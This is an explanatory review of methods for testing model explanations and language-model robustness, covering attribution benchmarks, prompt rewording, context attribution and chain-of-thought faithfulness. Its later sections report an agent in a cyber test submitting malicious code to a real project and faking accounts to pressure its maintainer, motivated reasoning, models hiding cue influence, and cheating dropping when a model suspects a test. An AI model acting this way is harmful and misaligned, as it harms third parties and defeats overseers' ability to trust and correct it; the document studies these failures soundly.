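In large comparisons, the top-ranked attribution method often depends on the test. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites LATEC, a 2024 benchmark that evaluated 17 methods with 20 measures in 7,560 combinations and found that conflicting measures made the rankings unreliable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports an earlier finding by Richard Tomsett and colleagues that the method ranked highest by one test is often ranked lowest by another.

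Reversing the order in which features are removed can change the result. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), some explanation methods look faithful when testers remove the most important features first but not when they start with the least important. This happens with ROAR as well as with tests that don't retrain the model. Both results can be right, because an explanation can identify the few most important features correctly and still rank the rest in the wrong order.

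Some tests do agree. In the document models, Saifullah and colleagues found strong correlations between the rankings from several tests, including sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and the average fall along a deletion curve. Neither monotonicity nor a version of infidelity that adds noise to the baseline correlated with any other test, and they consider both unreliable. That is plausible, since both also had trouble telling the attribution methods apart. The lack of correlation alone would not prove it, because infidelity checks the sizes of the attributions while many of the other tests use only their order. Agreement doesn't prove that the other tests are right either, because they all replace features with baseline values, and an unsuitable baseline could bias them all in the same direction.

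## How far do language models' answers shift when a prompt is reworded?

Rewording a prompt usually changes a language model's average accuracy by a few percentage points, though frequent typing errors or stray punctuation can change it much more. The average understates how many individual answers change, because answers that become wrong offset others that become right. Some of the changes that testers record have other causes. Models often answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, and scoring software sometimes marks a correct answer wrong because of its format.

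### When is a rewording harmless?

A tester can raise an income by exactly 1%, but changes in wording can't be measured out this way. Deleting "not" from "the applicant has not missed a payment" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while "the borrower has always paid on time" shares hardly any words with the original and means nearly the same thing. Testers therefore have to check that each rewording preserves the meaning. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), for example, accepts a reworded problem only if its numbers and correct answer stay the same. For several kinds of change, it also uses a language model to check that the new text implies the original.

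A model's answers can flip more often when a paraphrase changes more of the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) paraphrased 100 descriptions of patients and asked Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, whether each patient could manage at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the edits.

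There is no obvious way to measure how far apart two free-text answers are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that a reply can stay similar overall while a key name, relation or conclusion changes. For example, a credit report that says a borrower "cannot" repay differs by only a few letters from one that says the borrower "can". Many tests avoid this problem by using questions with one correct answer and comparing only whether the model gets them right.

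### Subtracting the noise

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so their answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) sent each of 285 prompts to several models four times. Each prompt asked whether to attend first to a person or animal at low risk, or to an object about to suffer greater damage. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choice all four times on 87% to 93% of the prompts, depending on how much reasoning it did. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning switched off did so on only 65%.

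Suppose a lender asks a language model to decide on a written application, and the model declines it in 90% of runs. After a rewording, it declines in 70%. The chance that two runs disagree is then:

| Runs compared | Chance of different answers |
|---|---|
| Original and original | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% |
| Reworded and reworded | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% |
| Original and reworded | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% |

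The 18% is the noise floor, the flip rate that the tester would see without changing anything. Subtracting it from 34% leaves 16 points. But the reworded prompt also produces noisier answers, so part of those 16 points is extra randomness. Subtracting the average of the two noise levels, 30%, leaves 4%. For any two probabilities $p$ and $q$,

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\tfrac12\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2,$$

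and 4% is indeed the square of the 0.2 change in the probability of declining. It is often simpler to repeat both prompts and compare how often the model declines. With 100 runs of each, the difference of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.055, so it is clearly real. With 10 runs of each, the standard error is 0.17 and the tester can't conclude much.

Answers to an identical prompt vary negligibly between runs in some tests and substantially in others. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies models that watch a robot and rate its progress on an instruction. The ratings had a standard deviation of 0.09 when the same call was repeated and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction, so randomness accounted for only about 3% of the variance. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes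 10% to 34% of the variance to repeated sampling.

Setting a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero makes it pick the most likely token each time. This mostly hides the model's uncertainty, because a model split 51% to 49% between two answers will look consistent until a trivial edit to the prompt switches its answer. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that a test with a single run can't calculate its own noise floor, and uses three runs.

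### Brittlebench

The broadest test of rewording is Meta's *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026; revised October 2026), which altered the prompts of eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC and GPQA (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (writing short computer programs).

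The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the worst change in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. On the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6%, GPT-5 74.0% and Llama 3.1-8B 43.5%.

| Group | Examples | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level changes | typing errors, split words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
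| Padding | quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Augmentation | an added persona or emotional appeal | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrasing | new words or a new sentence structure | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline result is that average performance fell by as much as about 21%. The paper does not specify where this figure comes from, but the closest results are the 21.6 points that Llama 3.1-8B lost from changes involving quotation marks and the 21.3 points that Llama 3.3-70B lost on HumanEval, averaged over all the changes. The two commercial models did better. Averaged over the four groups, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points and GPT-5 lost 5.1.

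Even the word-level figures probably exaggerate what ordinary users would experience, because the standard setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typing error, and few people make that many.

Romanou and colleagues count a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to find it. A language model checked 2,400 prompts altered by the four riskiest word-level changes and found five failures (0.2%). Three human experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with the model 94% of the time. Most failures involved short but essential words, such as splitting "greater than".

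This check covered only the multiple-choice questions, but the largest fall in scores was in programming. Word-level changes cut Llama 3.3-70B's score on HumanEval from 47.6% to 1.8%, because the model copied broken words such as "numbe r" into its code, which failed to run. A good programmer would have corrected these words, but spelling matters more in code than in a history question, so it's doubtful that the changes were harmless.

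GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may not apply to the way many people use it. Evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its loss under word-level changes shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the opposite effect in GPT-5.4. With typing errors, its thinking mode lost an average of 14.7 points, more than its standard mode did, although the two were about equally accurate on clean prompts. That test used only 100 questions per task, so a difference of a few points between the modes could be due to chance.

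A single prompt change also altered the ranking of six open models, three Qwen and three Llama, in 63% of cases, counting any change in their order. Swapping two neighbours among six models lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. Adding spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, equivalent to one or two such swaps, while padding with blank lines gave 0.63, a large reordering. Some of the smaller changes might also have occurred if the researchers had rerun the original prompts.

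### How much of the variation comes from the prompt?

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts, one from differences in difficulty between questions and the other from differences between wordings of the same question. With $Y = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_{\text{items}}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \text{item}]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{items}}\big[\text{Var}(Y\mid \text{item})\big]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}.$$

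For example, a model might answer four questions, each in four wordings.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall accuracy is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only question 3 varies between wordings. Its variance is 0.25, so the average over the four questions is 0.0625. The prompt share is therefore 0.0625/0.234, or 27%, and item difficulty accounts for the other 73%.

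In the actual tests, the prompt share was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Each wording was run only once, so these shares are upper bounds. A model that was guessing on question 3 could have produced the same row without being sensitive to wording. Telling guessing apart from sensitivity to wording requires several runs of each wording and a third term in the formula for variation between runs.

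*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that randomness in their answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 problems, a typical pair has to differ by about 8 points to be statistically distinguishable when each model answers each problem once. Averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

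A model can have a high prompt share and still perform well. If a model were right on 95% of the wordings of every question, all the questions would be equally hard for it and the prompt share would be 100%. Romanou and colleagues give a similar explanation for MMLU and GPQA, where prompts accounted for more than half of the variance. Many models now do about equally well on these questions, so sensitivity to wording makes up more of the remaining variation.

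### Synonyms, sentence structure and names

Models' scores seem to fall more when words are replaced with synonyms than when sentences are restructured. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on MMLU, on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and on AMEGA (clinical cases). Synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 points for changes in sentence structure, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. The gap was smaller on the other two benchmarks.

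The synonyms did not always preserve the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew Maslow's theory hesitate. Llama 3.3-70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU in this study, but in Brittlebench, paraphrases with new words lowered its score by only 0.8 points on average across six benchmarks. The benchmarks differ, but the loss of technical terms probably explains part of the gap.

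The rankings on MMLU hardly changed, because most of the stronger models lost similar amounts of accuracy. The rankings were less stable on the other two benchmarks. Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, partly because the smallest models were close to guessing on the original questions and had little accuracy to lose.

Small models can be sensitive to very simple edits. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) took 677 GSM8K problems and either replaced the characters' names or changed how numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted how often a model solved the original but not the edited version.

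| Model | New names | Rewritten numbers | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

This flip rate counts answers that go from right to wrong after an edit but not those that go from wrong to right, so it differs from the loss of accuracy. If an edit spoils 10 answers in 100 and fixes 8, the flip rate is 10%, accuracy falls by 2 points, and 18 answers change between right and wrong. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found this kind of cancellation in four systems that answer questions about pathology images. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of their answers. Such changes matter even when accuracy stays the same, because correcting one patient's diagnosis doesn't help another patient whose diagnosis becomes wrong.

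Tests that reword only questions a model has already answered correctly also need to measure how often it fails when the same questions are repeated unchanged. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a model trained to write troublesome paraphrases rewrote questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly. Depending on the dataset and the version of the test, GPT-5 got about 5% to 10% of the questions wrong after one paraphrase, and 12% to 26% wrong on at least one of several paraphrases. But a model that answers each question correctly on 90% of runs would get 10% of such questions wrong on a second attempt, even with the wording unchanged.

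### Is the scoring to blame?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A common method for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer option and ignores what it writes. Other methods search the reply for an exact string. Both approaches can miss a correct answer if the reworded prompt leads the model to express it differently.

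Researchers gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions for six benchmarks, then had another language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28, which fell to 0.005 with the judge. The average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different versions of the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge made almost no difference on a set of maths problems, where the scoring software could already recognise equivalent expressions.

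This is strong evidence that rigid scoring can create most of an apparent effect, but it doesn't show that the answers themselves are stable. When people marked the replies to a sample of questions, all 12 prompt versions gave the same result, right or wrong, on 73% of questions overall and on only 52% in GPQA. On the other 27% overall, some versions led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. The paper's agreement statistic implies that the results for any two versions differed on at most about 9% of questions on average, which is low but not negligible. These tests also varied only the instructions and answer format, so they provide little evidence about the effect of typing errors or synonyms in the question itself.

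Romanou and colleagues let the models write freely and extracted the option placed inside an answer tag, rather than scoring probabilities. Formatting failures may still explain some of their largest effects. When the prompt included worked examples, quotation marks cut Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%, well below the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. The most likely explanation is that many replies contained no usable answer. Similarly, Han and colleagues required the answer after a fixed marker, and changing "$5" to "5 dollars" could affect how a model writes its final number. Such failures would still be a problem for a company whose software reads the replies automatically, but they would not mean that the model had lost the ability to solve the question.

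Using a language model as a judge does not fully solve the problem, because the judge has its own prompt. Hua and colleagues found nearly identical results with two different judges, but both were given the correct answer. A judge that must assess quality without one may give different verdicts when its instructions are reworded, which *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates.

### Newer models

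Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, and few rewording tests cover their successors. *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, the study of people, animals and objects at risk, included 262 paraphrases whose meaning the researchers had checked. They found no statistically reliable shift in the choices across four models, but they warn that this result doesn't extend to arbitrary rewording. As with the pathology systems, a stable average could hide changes in individual answers.

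Answers to open-ended tasks look less stable. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, asked models to describe an alien creature and counted how many of ten features, such as its senses and way of moving, differed in kind from those of animals on Earth. They tried five rewordings on four recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and collected ten descriptions per model for each rewording. GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 across the rewordings. They caution that random sampling may have contributed, but it probably accounts for only a small part of this 2.9-point range. GPT-6 Astra's scores for the standard prompt in the main test had a standard deviation of about 1.0, so five averages of ten descriptions would typically span only about 0.8 by chance. Length may matter more, because a feature that the description doesn't mention scores zero. A wording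 that prompts a longer description can therefore raise the score without making the creature any stranger.

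## Can changing part of a prompt show what drove a language model's answer?

Changing part of a prompt can show whether a language model's answer depends on that part, if the resulting shift is larger than the random variation between runs. A tester can delete sentences and measure how much less likely the answer becomes, but deleting one piece at a time fails when several parts of the prompt supply the same information. A tester can also add a misleading hint and check whether the answer follows it and whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. If the answer follows the hint but the reasoning leaves it out, the reasoning is incomplete but not necessarily deceptive.

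### Scoring sentences by deleting them

Many services give a language model documents to answer from, such as search results. The model may cite some of them, but a citation points to text that supports the answer, which may not be the text that produced it. Suppose the model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong date. No sentence supports that date, yet deleting the misread one would make the date less likely. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the text that produced the answer. Their method has six steps:

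1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection, giving each sentence an even chance of staying.
3. Calculate the probability that the model would give its original answer, word for word, from what is left.
4. Convert this probability $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value and so suit a linear formula better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 32 times, and fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present.
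6. Use each sentence's weight in the formula as its score.

The model doesn't write a new answer in step 3. It only scores the old one, so random sampling adds no noise. Write $g_i$ for the log-odds in round $i$, and let $v_{ij}$ be 1 if sentence $j$ stayed and 0 if not. The fit is then

$$\min_{b,w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(g_i-b-\sum_j w_jv_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|.$$

This method is close to LIME, with sentences as the features and a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a text about Antarctica that has 98 sentences. Without the penalty, 32 rounds couldn't determine 98 weights. The penalty helps only if few sentences matter. In this text, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and deleting both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects.

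Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the scores in two ways. First, they delete the top one, three or five sentences and measure how far the logarithm of the answer's probability falls. A fall in probability from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as ln 8, or 2.08. Second, they make new random deletions, add up the scores of the remaining sentences, and check whether these totals rank the deletions in the same order as the actual probabilities do. They ran both tests on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 rounds, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including deleting each sentence in turn. A method based on attention weights came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi.

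Both tests favor the method because they delete sentences, as it does. That matters less here than it did for photographs, because the scores are meant only to predict the effects of deletions. A more independent check used documents containing planted instructions that hijack the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time, though this is an easy case, as it was with planted triggers in images.

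Step 3 is awkward for a black-box tester. If a service returns log-probabilities only for the most likely next tokens, the tester can score a one-word answer in one query. A longer answer needs a separate query for each token, with the answer so far included each time, if the service allows that.

### When two documents state the same fact

Suppose a lender asks a language model whether an applicant has missed a payment. The bank statement and the credit report both record one, and either one alone is enough for the model to answer "yes" with a probability of 0.95. The last column shows the predictions of a linear formula fitted to all four combinations with equal weight and without the penalty.

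| Documents kept | Probability of "yes" | Log-odds | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.99 |
| Bank statement only | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.81 |
| Credit report only | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.19 |

Deleting either document alone changes nothing, so both score zero if the tester deletes them one at a time, as under the "or" rule for declining applicants. Random deletions sometimes remove both, so each document gets a weight of 2.94. These weights correctly show that both documents matter, but the formula wrongly predicts that deleting only one would lower the probability to 0.81.

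More copies make this worse. If five documents record the missed payment, a random deletion removes all five once in 32 rounds on average. Over 32 rounds, there is a 36% chance that this never happens, in which case all five documents score zero. Deleting suspected duplicates together avoids this problem, and the same method works for other redundant features.

A formula with a product term describes the two-document case exactly:

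$$\text{log-odds} = -2.94 + 5.89\,v_A + 5.89\,v_B - 5.89\,v_Av_B.$$

The negative last term means that the second document adds nothing once the first is present. Estimating these terms is difficult because there are so many possible ones, and 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs. In 2025, Justin Singh Kang, Landon Butler and colleagues addressed this with SPEX, which assumes that only a few interactions matter and chooses deletions that can identify them. Its successor, ProxySPEX, first fits decision trees to the results of the deletions, then extracts the interactions from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many queries.

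The two documents are interchangeable in all four rows, so even a perfect formula can't show which one the model used. The tester could edit the bank statement to show no missed payment and see which document the answer follows when the two conflict. But the model may use the documents differently when they agree.

The model's memory can also supply a fact that has been deleted from the prompt. Deleting every sentence in the documents that names the capital of France will hardly affect the answer "Paris". In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) look for signs of memory by comparing the model's internal representations with and without the documents. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish which source a particular answer came from. It also requires access that a black-box tester lacks. A cruder test that a black-box tester can run is to replace the fact in the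 documents with an invented one. If the answer changes to the invented fact, the model is using the documents.

### Getting by with fewer queries

Deleting each sentence in turn takes a lot of computation for long documents. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the result with less computation by scoring larger blocks of text before single sentences, and by using a smaller model to narrow down the candidates. This can miss repeated facts, because a block that duplicates another will look unimportant and may be dropped early. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses deletions to learn how to predict a deletion's effect from the model's attention weights. New prompts then need few or no deletions, but the tester must be able to see the attention weights.

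*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of earlier deletions to choose each new one. The method keeps an estimate of each segment's weight and of how uncertain that weight is. Before each query, it randomly draws a plausible set of weights and keeps the segments that look best under that draw, then updates its estimates with the result. More of the queries therefore include segments that look promising or whose weights are still uncertain. The method used up to 30% fewer queries while producing attributions at least as good, and it works with services that return token log-probabilities. Because its estimates are linear, it has the same difficulty with duplicates as ContextCite.

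### Adding a cue and reading the reasoning

The reverse test adds something to the prompt. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, and picks out the cases where the model switches to that answer. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Since the cue was the only change, the reasoning that accompanies a switch ought to mention it.

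Miles Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. One of their cues was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. Across 13 reasoning tasks, such cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer the cue suggested, and only one mentioned the cue. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of the cases where it used one.

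Such a percentage needs a correction for switches that would have happened without the cue. For example, a model might switch to the cued answer on 30 questions out of 100, and on 10 when the tester merely repeats the original prompt. If 12 of the 30 explanations mention the cue, the raw rate is 40%. But the cue probably didn't cause about 10 of the switches, so the rate among the other 20 could be as high as 60%.

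The rate also depends on how mentions are scored. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic classifiers to the same outputs of reasoning models. One classified 69.7% of the outputs as acknowledging the hint, and the other 82.6%. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, the gap was 43 points. A ten-point difference between two studies may come entirely from the scoring. The models also acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in the answers that users see.

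A planted cue tests only one influence. Katie Matton and colleagues, in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), instead change several concepts already in the question, one at a time. For each they compare the effect on the answer with how often the explanations cite that concept as a cause. With invented figures for a loan application:

| Concept changed | Effect on the probability of declining | Share of explanations that cite it |
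|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 90% |
| Missed payment | 0.10 | 80% |
| Postcode | 0.40 | 0% |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.69, so these explanations would mislead an applicant about what mattered most. On questions designed to reveal social bias, Matton and colleagues found explanations that hid the bias's influence. On medical questions, they found some that misstated which evidence affected the answer.

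In the most systematic recent test, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 5,000 prompts containing a cue about the user's preferences and 100 without one. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue suggests that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as an email search, and was either explicit (a summary of the preference) or implicit (the raw emails). They counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter standard than mentioning the cue.

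All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and also when it was implicit. The share of all cued answers in which a model followed the preference without saying so was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for tool results than for user messages. Instructing the models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed this gap in seven of them, but in four of those seven mainly because they followed preferences in user messages without saying so more often. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

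Part of the gap may simply come from coincidental matches. Each scenario has two sides, and the researchers cue each in turn. A model that ignored the cue but took a side anyway would match the cued side half the time, with no influence to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue, but a model can be undecided in one run and take a side in the next. Answers matched the cue 58% of the time for explicit cues in user messages and 43% for implicit cues in tool results. If implicit cues had less influence, a larger share of their matches would be coincidences, and the model's reasoning would appear to disclose influential cues less often than it did. Running the prompts without a cue several times would show how large this effect is.

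### What a silent shift proves

Suppose the lender's model declines an application in 40 of 100 runs. The tester adds a note saying that the branch manager expects a refusal, and the model declines in 70 of 100 runs without mentioning the note. The 30-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the note almost certainly affected the decisions. The model's stated reasoning therefore leaves out a cause that changed the outcome in about 30 runs.

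The tester can't identify those runs. If the note never turns a refusal into an approval, about 40 of the 70 refusals would have happened without it, and the reasoning in those 40 may not have left out anything important. So a silent shift is evidence about the set of runs, but only weak evidence about any single run.

The result also doesn't show that the model meant to hide the note's influence, since it may be unable to report it. The reasons it gives may also have played a part. If low income and high utilisation already made the case close, the note could have decided the outcome, and the explanation would be incomplete but not false. The test doesn't show how often cues affect answers in ordinary use, because the tester chose this cue for its likely effect.

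Mentioning a cue doesn't prove that a model's explanation is faithful. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examines a technique that alters a model's internal activity to make it acknowledge cues more often. The technique might also make the model follow the misleading cue more often, or discuss a cue that played no part in its answer. The paper therefore reports how often models use a cue, how often they acknowledge it, and how often they use it without acknowledging it. With the technique applied, the rate of unacknowledged use still ranged from about 0.19 to 0.77, depending on the cue.

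Researchers with access to a model's internals can compare the cues its output mentions with the cues that affect its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.006 between acknowledging an appeal to authority and a measure of the cue's influence inside the model. But this came from 30 selected cases, and the answer changed in only nine of them. Among those nine, the correlation was 0.58 but not statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether acknowledgment is related to influence.

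### Replaying an agent's conduct

The same comparison can test an explanation of what an agent, a language model that acts through tools, did. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network with internet access switched on. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

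Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas". This suggested that it attacked because it took them for part of the exercise, in which case learning that they were real should have made an attack less likely. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident:

1. They took the model's summary of its earlier work, as it stood just before a key step, and corrected wording that described real people as simulated.
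2. They added up to 16 clarifications in random combinations, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator standing in for the internet, and recorded whether it pursued the attack. They did this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

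The clarifications changed what the model said about an attack without changing its behavior. With about four of them, it said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16, it pursued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

That last result serves as a control. The instruction cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%, so the summary was affecting the model and the replay could detect a change in behavior. This makes it less likely that the clarifications failed because of a fault in the method.

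However, even with an attack rate of 100%, the clarifications may have made the model less inclined to attack, just as a lender's estimate can fall a long way and stay above the cut-off. Attacks in all 25 runs are also compatible with a true rate as low as 89%, at 95% confidence. The summary also described an attack already under way, so the replay shows that these facts didn't stop Mythos 5 from continuing, but they might have kept it from starting.

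The researchers changed several facts at once, so the replay gives no separate score for each. If the attack rate had fallen, they could have estimated which clarifications mattered by fitting a linear formula to the random combinations, as ContextCite does. But the rate didn't fall even with all 16 clarifications, so there was no effect to divide among them.

The replay leaves uncertain whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its targets were simulated, since the model could still draw the wrong conclusion from the changed evidence. In some runs it continued to state that the maintainer was simulated despite the clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid justification in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was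 simulated. One was inferring that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 also stated that the maintainer was simulated more often as an attack went on, although another model judged that the new information was evidence against this in 18 of 25 runs. This pattern fits motivated reasoning well, but the researchers lacked the training data to explain where it came from.

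The gap between what a model says and what it does depends partly on the question it is asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. Testers who compare an agent's statements with its actions should therefore word the question in several ways.

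The seventh model, Anthropic's later Opus 5.5, never continued the attack, which may partly reflect its greater tendency to suspect that it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how such a suspicion affects behaviour. Adding one line, which told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the rate at which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on a task from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. But if a model behaves this differently when it expects a test, a replay that it recognises as a test may greatly understate how often it would do the same thing in real use.

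## What can these scores miss?

If a prediction shifts repeatedly, and by more than it varies randomly between runs, that proves the output depends on what the tester changed. Finding no shift proves much less, because the model may respond to other values or in other cases. Even an accurate score can mislead people who use it to decide which way to change a feature, whether a lender discriminates, or what makes borrowers default.

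### One shift outweighs many failures to find one

Suppose a lender's model uses income only for self-employed applicants. A tester who replaces the incomes of 500 salaried applicants will see no shift in the model's estimates. If the tester then replaces a self-employed applicant's income, and the estimate moves from 0.30 to 0.20 every time the tester repeats the query, that one result is enough to show that the model uses income. The 500 earlier results were correct, but they covered only salaried applicants.

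The change may include more than the tester intended, such as the unfamiliar shape that a grey patch adds to a photograph.

To prove that a model ignores a feature, the tester has to try every input, which is rarely possible, or know something about the model in advance.

### Two models with the same attribution

An attribution can be identical for two models that respond in opposite ways to the same change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can happen with any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output over a reference group:

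$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X).$$

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP with marginal replacement has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

The applicant earns 4,000, and the four people in the reference group earn 4,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 8,000. All of them have a utilisation of 0.5, so only income differs. The first model is the lender's formula. In the second model, the estimate rises by 0.05 for every thousand of income up to 5,000 and falls by 0.11 for every thousand above that.

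| Income | Lender's formula | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 4,000 (the applicant) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 7,000 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 8,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Average over the reference group | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Attribution for income | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An applicant who sees the score of 0.10 may conclude that earning more would help. Earning another 1,000 a month lowers the estimate to 0.25 and brings an approval under the lender's formula, but raises the estimate to 0.35 under the second model.

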